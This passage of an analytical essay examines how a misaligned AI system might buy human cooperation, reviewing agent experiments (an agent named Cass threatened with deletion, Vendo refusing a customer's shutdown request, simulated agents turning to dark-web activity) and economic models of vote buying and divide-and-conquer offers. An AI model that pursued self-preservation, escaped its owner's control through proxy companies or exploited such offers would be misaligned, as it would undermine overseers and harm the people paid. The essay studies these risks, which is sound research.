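By August the San Francisco shop had made sales but no profit, and Andon Labs said it had never expected one. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. If that is right, the losses matter little to Andon Labs, and Luna can keep paying people as long as the company thinks the publicity is worth funding. An AI system can therefore hire people without first earning money, as long as someone else funds it. The funder can also withdraw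 the money, and here Andon Labs also holds the lease, the card and the employment contracts.

### An agent under threat of deletion

In 2026, Hannah Fry, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis ran a cheaper experiment. They built an agent called Cass and gave it a payment card, email and social media accounts for about two weeks. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes what happened.

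Fry's team asked Cass to buy 50 paperclips. It found a bargain but could not get past the checks that websites use to keep bots out, and the attempt cost more than $100 in computing. Cass did better at setting up a business. It designed a mug with a programmer's joke on it and opened an online shop without being told how.

The team then told Cass that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold a mug by 9 a.m. Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor to explain its deadline, pitched the mug to the Science Museum and sent many messages and posts, but sold nothing.

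Cass may have been seeking money in order to survive, which is one of the motives people fear in a misaligned system, or it may only have been doing its task. Fry's team had supplied both the target and the penalty, and an agent with no interest in its own survival would also have tried hard to sell a mug. Researchers could test the two explanations by telling the agent that it will keep running whatever happens to the shop, and seeing whether it tries less hard. They could also offer it a way to avoid deletion that has nothing to do with mugs. Cass's email to the editor was not simply an offer to trade, since it asked for sympathy as well as a sale.

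Cass was also bad at protecting what it had. Fry joined the group chat from another phone number, posing as George, an engineer whom the team had told Cass not to trust with anything sensitive. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass handed over its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website. An agent this easy to fool would struggle to keep a large sum of money for long. Fry's team had also supplied the card and could have cancelled it.

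### Assigned aims and unintended ones

These agents could find workers, agree on terms and spend money, although they needed a lot of help. This reasonably supports the premise that an AI system can obtain what people want, at least while someone is willing to give it an account. The agents' weaknesses may not last, because scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly.

The cases offer much less evidence about misalignment. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, and Fry's team told Cass to sell a mug. A faithful agent and one with hidden aims could both have hired the same shop assistants at the same wage. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find spending that did not serve the assigned goal, such as shop money spent on servers the shop didn't need. Luna bought 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom, but it offered the 999 it didn't need for sale, which looks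 more like a mistake than a plan to gather resources.

Refusing to shut down is not clear evidence of misalignment either. When Andon Labs let Fortune's staff try a purchasing agent called Vendo, one of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and Lichtenberg reports that it refused. Vendo had also rejected a forged letter of approval from senior staff. An agent that obeyed shutdown requests from any customer would be useless to its owner, but refusing to obey Andon Labs would have been much more worrying.

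A simulation gives some evidence that an ordinary goal can lead an agent to do things its owner would not want. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of simulated small businesses, many of which went bankrupt. The pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents used, and they often chose harmful solutions, including activity on the dark web. This is a safety problem, but the agents were trying to make money for the business, as instructed. The trade scenario requires a system that has a different goal and uses the business to achieve it.

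The scenario also requires an AI system that no longer depends on its owner's card. The AI gains this independence by paying accountants to act as directors of new companies. Neither Luna nor Cass did anything similar. The closest case is the account fraud on RentAHuman, where posters offered people money to open accounts for someone else to use. An AI system that bought such an account would no longer need its owner's permission to spend, but the person who opened the account would remain the registered holder, and the provider could still close it.

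## Offers that pay each person and harm the group

Being able to pay people helps an AI system only if they accept its offers. The second premise of the scenario is that each person does better by accepting, given what everyone else is doing. The same is true of most trade, but these offers could also leave everyone who accepts them worse off than if they had all refused. Economists have studied such offers for decades, mostly in company takeovers and vote buying, and their models give fairly precise conditions for when the offers work.

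### A thousand offers of $50

Suppose an AI system offers 1,000 people $50 each to sign a form, which takes no effort. Each signature gives the system slightly more influence, which eventually costs each of the 1,000 people $0.10, whether or not they signed. Everyone knows all of this.

Someone who signs receives $50 and loses $0.10 because of her own signature, so signing leaves her $49.90 better off than refusing. Other people's choices affect her total loss but not this difference.

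| Other people who sign | She refuses | She signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | +$49.90 |
| 499 | −$49.90 | $0 |
| 999 | −$99.90 | −$50.00 |

If all 1,000 sign, each receives $50 and loses $100, ending up $50 worse off than if nobody had signed. Game theorists call a choice a dominant strategy if it is better whatever other people do. They call a situation a prisoner's dilemma if everyone has a dominant strategy but would all prefer another possible result to the one those strategies produce.

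The $0.10 loss to each of the other people is an externality, a cost or benefit that a choice brings to people who had no part in it. One signature does $100 of damage, but the signer bears only a thousandth of it.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If each signature cost everyone $0.04 instead, all 1,000 people would end up $10 better off. The group loses only if each signature costs each person more than $0.05. If the task in the original example also took $40 worth of each person's time, accepting would still leave a person $9.90 better off than refusing, but each person would end up $90 worse off if everyone accepted.

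The example also assumes that people care only about their own gains and losses. Each signature costs the other 999 people a total of $99.90, so anyone who cared half as much about a stranger's loss as about her own would refuse the $50.

The system is paying far more than it has to. A selfish person would sign for anything above $0.10, so the system could offer everyone $0.11 and buy all the signatures for $110. If the same people negotiated as a group, they would want at least $100,000.

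### One buyer and many sellers

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) gives a general model of situations like this. One party, called the principal in contract theory, makes offers to many people, and how well each of them does depends on what all of them accept. The model covers shareholders who sell to a corporate raider who would loot the company, and workers who each promise an employer not to join a union. In the trade scenario, the AI system is the principal.

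A principal has to make accepting at least as good for each person as being the only one to refuse. In the example, a lone refuser loses $99.90 and an unpaid signer would lose $100, so a payment of $0.10 is enough. Segal shows that the principal's profit therefore equals the total gain of everyone, including the principal, minus the sum of what each person would get by being the only one to refuse.

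Suppose the influence is worth G to the AI system. The total gain is then G − $100,000, and the thousand payoffs from refusing add up to −$99,900. Subtracting those payoffs from the total gain leaves G − $100, which is the value of the influence minus a thousand payments of $0.10. The system would go ahead whenever the influence was worth more than $100 to it, even though the harm is $100,000.

The problem comes from the harm to people who do not sign. If only signers suffered, a refuser would lose nothing, and the system would have to pay each signer the full $100. It would then go ahead only if the influence was worth more than all the damage. Segal proves more generally that a principal making public offers chooses an efficient amount of trade if the trade does not affect people who refuse. If the trade harms them, and the total gain depends only on the amount of trade, the principal trades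 at least the efficient amount, and in many applications more.

The technical meaning of "efficient" used here fits a misaligned AI system poorly because it counts the gain to the principal, in this case the system itself. If the influence were worth $1 million to the system, buying the signatures for $50 each would be efficient even though all 1,000 people would lose. Most people would probably not accept a misaligned system's gain as compensation for their losses. For the trade scenario, efficiency matters less than the fact that they would have rejected the offer if they had decided together.

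Making the offers public would not help. Segal finds that public and private offers lead to the same outcome when the harm to each person does not depend on what that person accepted. The $0.10 loss meets this condition because it falls equally on signers and refusers.

The AI system could also offer a more elaborate contract, a single agreement that it asks all 1,000 people to join. If everyone joins, nobody signs a form and each person pays the system $99, for a total of $99,000. If anyone stays out, the other 999 must sign. Staying out would cost that person $99.90, so joining is slightly better. Segal proves that contracts of this general type are efficient, since they prevent trades that do more harm than good. But this one is a threat by Nozick's test, because it makes refusing worse than if the system had proposed nothing. It therefore falls outside the trade scenario.

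It would also be unlikely to work in a large group. The contract makes each person pivotal, so her choice alone changes the collective outcome. This requires the principal to know that a missing reply is a refusal, but letters get lost and telephones break. If each of 1,000 people had a 1% chance of failing to reply by accident, the chance of hearing from all of them would be about 1 in 23,000. Segal shows that as a group grows, the outcome approaches one in which people take the total amount of trade as given, as long as such accidents do not become rare too quickly. The same happens without accidents if the harm rises smoothly and no contract lets one person's answer change the total much.

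A courier who thinks her delivery will make no real difference to the system's influence is therefore probably right, so giving her more accurate information about its effect would not solve the problem.

### Buying a vote for a penny

A single vote can decide whether a harmful proposal passes, which seems to make votes harder to buy than signatures. The person who casts the deciding vote brings her whole loss on herself, so a buyer has to offer enough to cover it. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) showed that the buyer may only have to promise this payment, without actually making it.

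In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours own a green space together. A property developer wants to buy it for a very low price and fill it with houses. The sale goes ahead if at least two of the neighbours vote for it. Suppose each neighbour would lose $10,000 from the sale, so all three would vote no if left alone.

The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that yes vote turns out to be pivotal. One neighbour's results then look like this:

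| The other two votes | She votes no | She votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | +$0.01 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | +$0.01 |
| Both yes | −$10,000 | −$9,999.99 |

If the other two vote the same way, her vote can't change whether the sale goes ahead, but she gets a penny for voting yes. If they split, voting yes makes the sale go ahead and costs her $10,000, but the developer pays her $10,000 and a penny. Either way, she is a penny better off voting yes.

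The other two neighbours face the same choice, so all three vote yes. The sale would have gone ahead even if one of them had voted no, so none of the votes was pivotal and the developer owes nobody the $10,000. The developer pays three cents in total to get the sale approved, and the neighbours together lose $30,000.

Nobody has deceived the neighbours. Each of them could read all three contracts, correctly predict the result and still vote yes. They could also meet and promise one another to vote no, but each would gain a penny by breaking the promise.

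The result depends on several assumptions. The developer must see how each person voted, since otherwise it could not tell whose vote was pivotal. The neighbours must believe that it will pay what it promised, and they must be unable to make binding promises to one another. They must also care only about the money and the sale, and feel no discomfort about voting yes. No rival can be bidding for their votes. The number of voters and the exact majority required don't matter, as long as the rule falls short of unanimity. Under unanimity every yes vote is pivotal, so the developer would have to pay all three neighbours in full.

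It matters whether the neighbours believe the developer would pay the $10,000, even though nobody collects it. If exactly two neighbours voted yes, both votes would be pivotal and the developer would owe $20,000. In an earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó (2000) considered voters who ignore promises that add up to more than the buyer stands to gain. Even then, if the three neighbours can see one another's offers, the developer can win for almost nothing as long as its gain exceeds the combined losses of at least one pair of neighbours. A buyer who could afford to pay for a majority can therefore win without paying that much. The developer benefits if the neighbours know how much it wants to win, which buyers usually try to hide.

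### Why buying more votes can cost less

A promise that depends on how other people vote is hard to explain, and a secret ballot makes it impossible to keep. Dal Bó calculates that if the developer could offer only a fixed sum for each person's own vote, it would have to pay two of the three neighbours in full, for a total of $20,000. In a larger committee with an odd number of members, it would have to compensate a bare majority.

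*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) found that fixed payments can be much cheaper when voters are unsure how much the others mind a proposal passing. In the paper's opening example, a proposal needs two votes out of three. If it passes, each voter suffers a loss between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only her own loss. The buyer wants to be certain of winning.

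If the buyer pays only two voters, the third votes no, so the proposal needs both paid votes. A paid voter who expects the other to vote yes knows that her own vote decides the outcome. To guarantee both votes even if each voter's loss is the largest possible, the buyer must offer each of them 1, for a total cost of 2.

Now suppose the buyer offers all three voters the same payment, b. Each votes yes if her loss is below some cutoff, v, and no if it is above. Because the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that any particular voter's loss is below v is simply v. A voter is pivotal if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which has a probability of 2v(1 − v). Voting yes costs her nothing unless she is pivotal, so its expected cost is her loss multiplied by that probability. A voter whose loss is exactly v is undecided when the payment equals this expected cost:

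b = v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v)

The right-hand side is 0 when v is 0, rises to a peak and returns to 0 when v is 1. Its slope is 4v − 6v², which is zero at v = 2/3. The peak is therefore 2 × 4/9 × 1/3 = 8/27, or about 0.30.

If the buyer offers slightly more than 8/27, no cutoff below 1 solves the equation. At any such cutoff, voters just above it would rather take the money, so the cutoff rises until everyone votes yes. The three payments total just over 8/9, less than half the cost of buying two votes at 1 each.

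The extra payment makes each voter less likely to be pivotal, so she needs less compensation for the risk of deciding the vote. In the end all three vote yes, so none is pivotal. The average voter loses 1/2 and receives 8/27, and about 70% of voters lose more than they are paid.

The saving grows with the size of the group. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that doubling both the number of voters and the number of votes required less than doubles the cost. For example, a proposal might need 501 votes from a group of 1,000 and cost each person between nothing and $100, with the losses spread evenly across that range. By their formula, the buyer could be certain of winning by paying everyone about $1.26, or roughly $1,260 in total. Buying 501 votes at $100 each would cost $50,100.

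Other patterns of losses can make it cheaper to leave some people out. The cheapest plan in the model is still to pay at least about 50% more voters than the proposal needs, or everyone if the group is too small for that. The more widely the possible losses vary, the more voters it is worth paying.

The two economists give voters some advantages that Dal Bó does not. The buyer can't tie payments to other people's votes, and if several patterns of voting are stable, the voters settle on one in which the proposal is least likely to pass. But the result depends on uncertainty. If all three voters were known to lose exactly 1/2, offering each slightly over 1/4 might fail, because one could vote yes while the other two held out, each knowing her vote was pivotal. The cheapest way to guarantee passage would again be to pay two voters their full loss.

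### From votes to errands

Most of what the AI system in the trade scenario buys resembles the 1,000 signatures more than the three votes. Each additional server or delivery adds a little to its influence, and there is no threshold it has to reach first. Because no single person's contribution matters much, the system can pay people a simple fee for their own work. It doesn't need to make Dal Bó's promises or know what anyone else decided.

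There may be hidden thresholds. For example, the system might at some point have servers in enough countries that no government could shut it down alone. The hosting firm that took it past that point would have had no way of knowing this when it accepted the contract. It would have seen only a small chance of being the decisive firm, roughly like a voter in a large group.

The signatures example is too favourable to refusing because it assumes that a refusal prevents $0.10 of harm to everyone. If another courier would take the same job, refusing prevents nothing. Dal Bó's 2000 paper expresses this reasoning as "if I don't do it then someone else will". That prediction can be accurate, even though it is often a poor moral excuse.

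The town council does vote on the power connection, but paying councillors for their votes would be bribery, and in the scenario nobody breaks the law. The system can still offer benefits to the town as a whole, such as tax revenue and a resurfaced road. Dal Bó points out that an outsider can sometimes make pivotal offers to whole constituencies instead of their representatives. A representative can then vote yes without angering voters, because the voters understand that the vote brings them the money. An ordinary lobby would find this hard to do, but a national government can do it by funding local projects. A very large taxpayer might find it easier than a lobby would but harder than a government would.

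### Scruples and penalties

A penny is enough in Dal Bó's example only because the neighbours don't mind the act of voting yes. Dal Bó also considers voters who do mind, perhaps because it goes against their conscience or because the people they represent will punish them. The developer has to compensate these voters for the shame or punishment, since they bear it whether or not the sale goes ahead. If each neighbour would pay $100 to avoid the shame of voting yes, the total price rises from three cents to just over $300.

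This is a large increase, but the developer still pays only for the shame, not for the $30,000 of damage. The price keeps rising with the cost of the act. Once that cost is more than twice the harm from the sale, buying two votes outright is cheaper than paying all three neighbours.

A penalty has the same effect only if it depends on what the individual did. In Dal Bó's 2000 paper, a president will dismiss a regulator for approving a bad project, so a company that wants to corrupt the regulator must offer at least the value of the job. If the president instead threatens to dismiss a whole committee whenever it approves a bad project, the threat does nothing against pivotal offers. Each member would lose her job if the project passed, however she had voted, so the dismissal only adds to the collective harm.

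By the same reasoning, telling couriers that everyone will suffer if the AI system becomes powerful should not change a selfish courier's choice. If the fee is $50 per delivery, an enforced fine of $60 per delivery would change it.

People's scruples would hinder the system less when it has many people to choose from. If it needs 1,000 couriers and can advertise to hundreds of thousands of people, it has to satisfy only the 1,000 who mind least. But if it needs one particular official's signature, that official could stop it by refusing on moral grounds.

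### Agreements to refuse

The people in these examples would do better if they could make binding agreements with one another. The 1,000 could sign a contract under which anyone who accepts the system's offer pays $50 to the others. Accepting would leave a person $0.10 worse off than refusing, so everyone would refuse. Dal Bó shows that a committee can raise the price of its votes as high as it likes this way if its members have enough money and can enforce the payments. Political parties may do something similar when they discipline members who vote against the party.

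But joining the contract has the same problem as the original offer, because a person who stays out can take the $50 while everyone else is bound to refuse. The contract could be written to take effect only if all 1,000 people join. That would make each of them pivotal, but one lost reply would keep the contract from taking effect. A smaller group in which people know one another has a better chance of cooperating, particularly if they expect to deal with each other again.

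A committee can also protect itself by changing its voting rule. Dal Bó considers a committee that hears the offers and then holds a secret ballot on whether to require unanimity. Members vote for the change, which makes each of them pivotal, so the buyer can no longer gain influence almost for free. But if the change itself requires everyone's support, the buyer can block it by paying one member, which costs $10,000 in the example. If any single member can make the change, purchases that do more harm than good are ruled out, but one person can also veto a project that would benefit almost everyone.

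Couriers, electricians and hosting firms in a dozen countries have no such committee and no shared rule to change, and most don't know who the system's other suppliers are. The absence of binding agreements is probably the condition in these models that an AI system with thousands of suppliers would meet most easily.

### Seeing how people chose

The published version of *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) describes the ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition for costless influence. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports a related result about teamwork. If a principal can base each person's reward on what the others visibly did, tiny bonuses are enough to make everyone work. If the principal sees only the joint result or each person's own action, it may have to pay some people more than others, even when they are identical.

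An AI system can usually check whether its suppliers did what it paid for, such as delivering a parcel. It can therefore offer a simple fee and withhold payment until the job is done. Buying votes is harder, because a secret ballot prevents the buyer from checking how people voted.

Some online organisations have no such protection. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members vote with digital tokens, usually with one vote per token. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) explains that a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, can both pay for votes in a DAO and check that the sellers cast them as agreed. This deals with both observation and trust. *B-Privacy* (2025) finds that bribery becomes cheaper as the buyer learns more about how people voted. Spreading the tokens among many people does not necessarily help. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs,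 points out that small holders have little to lose from a bad decision and little influence over it, so their votes may be cheap.

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes Andrew Miller's idea for corrupting a system that relies on people to report honestly. In the version in *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, a forum post from the same month, an attacker wants to steal 25 bitcoins from everyone and promises 25.01 to each person who helps, payable only if the attack fails. Helping is the dominant strategy, so the attack succeeds and the attacker pays nothing. This resembles the developer's offer to the neighbours. The promise would sound absurd coming from a person, but a smart contract that already held the money would make it believable. The attacker would still need to have the money up front.

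People sell votes in DAOs, though usually for simpler payments. In April 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, a buyer paid about $10,000 in cryptocurrency for the votes attached to 19.3 million tokens. The tokens were worth more than $6.5 million, so the votes cost less than 0.2% of the tokens' value. That price is less surprising given that the owners kept their tokens and gave up their votes in only one election. The purchase failed because it lifted the buyer's candidate only into the top five, and only the top three won seats, as participants noted in *DAO Discussion*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum.

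### Rival buyers

Dal Bó's developer is the only bidder. If a conservation group also made offers to the neighbours, the votes would no longer be almost free. A contributor to the Arbitrum thread argued that more competition between buyers would push up the price of votes. But Dal Bó adds that influence can stay nearly free if a rival has to pay even a small cost to enter the bidding, and that competition does not always prevent harmful outcomes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff describe earlier models with two vote buyers, in which the first buys a large majority to make it expensive for the second to win people back.

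The rival protects the group only if it pays people to refuse the work. A second AI system that also needed couriers would drive up their wages, and the first system might then be able to afford fewer of them, but the couriers who accepted would still add to the influence of one system or the other.

In the signature example, a rival would have to offer each person more than $49.90 to turn down the AI system's $50. This would cost about $50,000 and prevent $100,000 of harm, so the 1,000 people would gain by funding it together, at least until the system raised its offer. But each refusal would be worth only $0.10 to any one of them, and each would prefer the others to pay.

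## How each acceptance makes refusal more expensive

In the 1,000-signature example, signing left a person $49.90 better off than refusing, however many others had signed. Many real choices depend more on what other people have done. A courier who belongs to a busy local booking service can comfortably turn down an exclusive contract from an AI system. If most of her colleagues have already left for such contracts, the service may be about to close, and she will lose much more by refusing. The early acceptances have left her with worse alternatives, so the system could hire her for less than it paid them. She may also find it hard to leave later, which matters for the premise that the system's influence lasts.

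*Contracts and externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2006) studies a principal who offers contracts to a group of people, where each acceptance leaves the people still without a contract worse off. Earlier models often relied on people failing to coordinate. In one such model, from *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991), a monopolist has 100 customers and a rival needs 15 of them to be viable. Once 86 customers have agreed not to deal with the rival, it stays out. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so they can all end up signing even if they would all have been better off refusing.

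That outcome depends on each customer being pessimistic about the others. Genicot and Ray assume that people never get stuck in this way, and the principal still succeeds. If it can approach each person only once, it first offers several people good but differing terms at the same time. It then approaches the rest one at a time with much worse offers, close to the lowest outside option anyone could have.

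### Three couriers

In a made-up example, three independent couriers, Ana, Ben and Carla, share a booking line, and customers call it more often when more couriers use it. A courier working alone earns $100 a week, two earn $200 each, and three earn $300 each. An AI system tries to get all three to work only for it, and each would be worth $240 a week to it. It makes each courier one offer, in alphabetical order, and everyone can see who has accepted.

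Suppose Ana refuses. Ben knows that if he refuses too, so will Carla, because she can earn $300 on the booking line, which is more than the system would pay her. All three would then stay free, so Ben would want at least $301 to sign. Carla could still earn $200 alongside Ana, so she would want $201. The system would lose $61 a week on Ben and gain only $39 on Carla, so it would give up. Refusing is therefore worth $300 to Ana, and the system has to offer her $301.

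After Ana signs, Ben is in a much weaker position. He and Carla could earn $200 each if they both refused, but the system can offer Carla $201 and still make a profit. She would take it, leaving Ben to earn $100 alone. He therefore accepts $101, and so does Carla, who now has nobody to share the line with.

The system pays $503 a week for work worth $720 to it, while the couriers' total income falls from $900 to $503. Ben and Carla have not misjudged anything. They could agree to refuse, but Carla would gain a dollar by breaking the agreement.

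The offers also depend on how much the system values the work:

| Value of each courier to the system | Weekly offers to Ana, Ben and Carla | Couriers' total income |
|---|---|---|
| $190 | None | $900 |
| $240 | $301, $101, $101 | $503 |
| $260 | $101, $101, $101 | $303 |

At $190, the system can't afford to hire Carla away from Ben for $201, so Ben can hold out for $201 himself. Signing all three would cost $603 and bring in only $570, so the system leaves them alone. At $260, it would still make $18 by signing Ben and Carla if Ana refused. Her refusal would no longer protect her or the others, so she gets the same poor offer they do. A buyer that values influence highly can therefore pay less for it. Dal Bó's property developer had a similar advantage when the neighbours knew how much it wanted to win.

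These offers come close to coercion, which the trade scenario excludes. Ben's $101 beats his alternative, but that alternative is poor only because the system has just signed Ana. If the system signed her to weaken his position, it resembles the island employer who stops people from building boats. If it simply needed three couriers, it looks more like an ordinary business, though the contracts would be the same in both cases.

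### Where the mechanism applies

In much of the economy, people's alternatives to signing up improve when others sign up. If the system hires ten of a town's twelve electricians, the other two will have more customers and can raise their prices. Each acceptance makes the next one more expensive for the system, which is the reverse of what happens with the couriers.

Genicot and Ray's result therefore applies to people who benefit from one another's independence, such as couriers with a shared booking line or workers in a union. It also requires that the contracts make people unavailable to others. An electrician who spends an afternoon repairing the system's generator can work for other customers the next day, so most of the errands in the trade scenario do not lower anyone's outside option.

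The town council is a better example. If it had refused the first power connection, it would have gone without some tax revenue and a resurfaced road. Five years later, other employers may have moved away because the system's warehouses took the available land and electricity, and the council may have hired teachers with the new revenue. Refusing to renew the connection could then mean closing a school.

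*Bonded Labor and Serfdom* (Genicot, 2001) describes a historical version of the problem. Labourers have often entered bondage voluntarily because they had nothing better available. Genicot shows that the existence of bonded labour can itself keep better options from developing. A ban may therefore help the labourers whose choice it removes, by encouraging those options to develop. The same argument could support banning some exclusive contracts with AI systems, but only where the contracts keep alternatives from developing.

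### How long people can hold out

Ana, Ben and Carla each receive only one offer. Genicot and Ray also consider a principal who can return to people who have refused. Several outcomes are then possible. In some of them people delay the principal, but they "must succumb in finite time".

An earlier version of the paper, *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003), shows that the longest possible delay grows without limit as people value future income almost as much as present income. Even then, each person's average income over time, with later income counting slightly less, stays clearly below what it would be if everyone remained free.

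This result assumes that nobody intervenes. In the trade scenario, the developers discover the system's aims after two years, so suppliers who could refuse for three years would have held out long enough. Refusing could therefore be valuable even if it only delayed the same contracts.

A rule that everyone must receive the same offer would protect the three couriers, because they would refuse any common fee below $300 and the system can pay at most $240. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested a similar idea in an experiment based on the monopolist's problem. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more likely if the seller could offer them different terms. Sellers who could vary their terms also responded to communication with divide-and-conquer offers,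 which are generous to some buyers and poor to the rest. So suppliers who can talk to each other may still be vulnerable if the system can set a separate price for each.

### Private offers

Ana's contract weakens Ben's bargaining position only if he knows about it. An AI system that bargains with thousands of people separately, in private messages, may therefore be unable to play them off against one another. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers can work when everyone sees them, but not when they are private and people hold passive beliefs, meaning that someone who gets an unexpected offer assumes everyone else received the offers she had originally expected.

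Suppose only Ben and Carla share the booking line, and the system offers Ben $201 and Carla $101 at the same time. If the offers are public, Ben accepts regardless of what Carla does, because he can earn at most $200 without the system. Carla knows this, so she accepts her $101. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* analyses general schemes of this kind, in which the principal ranks people and secures their acceptances in that order.

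If the offers are private, the system can save $100 a week by quietly lowering Ben's offer to $101, which he would accept because he expects Carla to sign and leave him with $100. Carla can work this out, so she can no longer count on Ben having received an offer he would certainly accept. They might still both sign for $101, but only if each expected the other to sign, which is the pessimism Genicot and Ray ruled out.

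*Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) reaches the same conclusion in the monopolist's setting, for both passive and "wary" beliefs. A buyer with wary beliefs assumes that the seller chose the other offers to suit itself, given the one she received. The working-paper version of *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2008) reports supporting experimental evidence that secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude a rival profitably.

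A system that wanted to divide its suppliers would therefore have a reason to publicise some of its contracts, particularly generous early ones. Publicising them could weaken the remaining suppliers, but it would also help an investigator find out how much the system had bought. The system could avoid attention by keeping a contract private, but that contract would then do little to weaken the other suppliers.

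Privacy is not a dependable safeguard, though. A courier with symmetric beliefs would assume from a low offer that everyone had received one, and might conclude that the booking line was finished. *Testing Passive versus Symmetric Beliefs in Contracting with Externalities* (Zhang, 2021) provides a statistical test of which beliefs people hold. A principal may also prefer secrecy for other reasons. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (Li, 2025) shows that public contracts can leave a principal worse off than private ones when the principal can contract with one party but not with another whose behaviour also matters.

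Private bargaining would not have helped the 1,000 people who sold their signatures, because the system did not need to show anyone that the others had signed.

### How refusals spread or stop

The couriers' dependence on each other can also work against the system. Suppose Ben and Carla, now on $101 each, may end their contracts whenever they like. Neither wants to leave alone, because they would earn only $100. If a charity promised Ben an extra $2 a week for as long as he was alone, he would leave, and Carla could then join him and earn $200. The system could still afford to keep her by offering $201, but Ben's departure would have almost doubled what it had to pay her.

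Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives a simple account of how such decisions can spread. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before she does. Thresholds differ because people stand to gain or lose different amounts by acting. For example, Granovetter expects teachers without tenure, who are easier to dismiss, to want more colleagues on strike before they join.

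Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop after one broken window. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as radicals and the second as law-abiding people watching a troublemaker.

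The same calculation works for refusals. Suppose the developers ask 100 hosting firms to drop the AI system, and each firm waits for a certain number of competitors to cancel first, because it does not want to hand them a good customer. If each firm has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, they all cancel. If the firm that was waiting for one cancellation decides to wait for two, only the first firm cancels. This does not mean that the other firms did not care.

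For any group, the model calculates the outcome one step at a time. If r(t) is the share who have acted by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is at most x, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when too few people have acted to meet anyone else's threshold. Granovetter applies this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with the average fixed at 25. As the spread of the thresholds widens, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, passes about 12.2.

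An AI system that knew every firm's threshold could exploit this by paying the firm with threshold 1 a little extra to stay. But it would rarely have such precise information, and real behaviour is less mechanical than the example. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated groups whose members occasionally acted before reaching their threshold or failed to act after reaching it. A small amount of this randomness made the outcome much less sensitive to one missing person. It could also set off a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first, and both effects were stronger in larger groups. With 100 firms, one is quite likely to cancel before reaching its threshold and restart the cascade that the payment had stopped.

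In the simple version of Granovetter's model, people can see what everyone else is doing. Couriers who work separately cannot, so hundreds of them could refuse a job without knowing about each other. People may also be influenced more by friends than by strangers. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person with a threshold of 50% sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 and does not join. If 15 of those rioters are among her 20 friends in the crowd, and she gives friends twice the weight of strangers, the share she perceives rises to 52.5% and she joins.

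A public list of the firms that had cancelled could therefore help refusals spread, or discourage them if it stayed nearly empty. It would make no difference in a case like the 1,000 signatures, where each person loses the same amount by refusing, however many others refuse.

### Gradual disempowerment

People's alternatives could also shrink without an AI system making offers to anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they have always needed people. People influence these institutions visibly through voting and consumer choice, but *Gradual Disempowerment* puts more weight on the less visible influence they have by doing the work, paying taxes and complying with rules.

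In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and labour has received about 60% of output for more than a century. Someone who buys a coffee usually has the money because somebody needs her work. States have had to educate their workers and keep the goodwill of their taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful ideologies were similarly limited, because an ideology that badly damaged its community tended to disappear with it.

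If AI does most of this work, the pressure to look after people weakens. The paper describes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever through investments or government payments, but they have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

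An existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to its citizens because it taxes them less. This supports the claim that governments neglect citizens more as they depend on them less, but it is weaker evidence that the neglect would be severe. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, still taxes its citizens, and has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues. Established institutions may therefore protect people for some time after a government's dependence on them begins to fall. No state has yet been able to do without human workers and officials altogether, so the strongest form of the claim is hard to test.

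Kulveit and colleagues anticipate that people might use one institution to correct another, for instance by asking the state to share out the profits from AI. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their taxes, so solving the economic problem would weaken them politically. The paper's term for this is "shifting the burden". The risk seems real, but not a reason to expect every correction to fail, since voters who still controlled the government could set the terms of the payments in advance.

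### What a purposeful system could use

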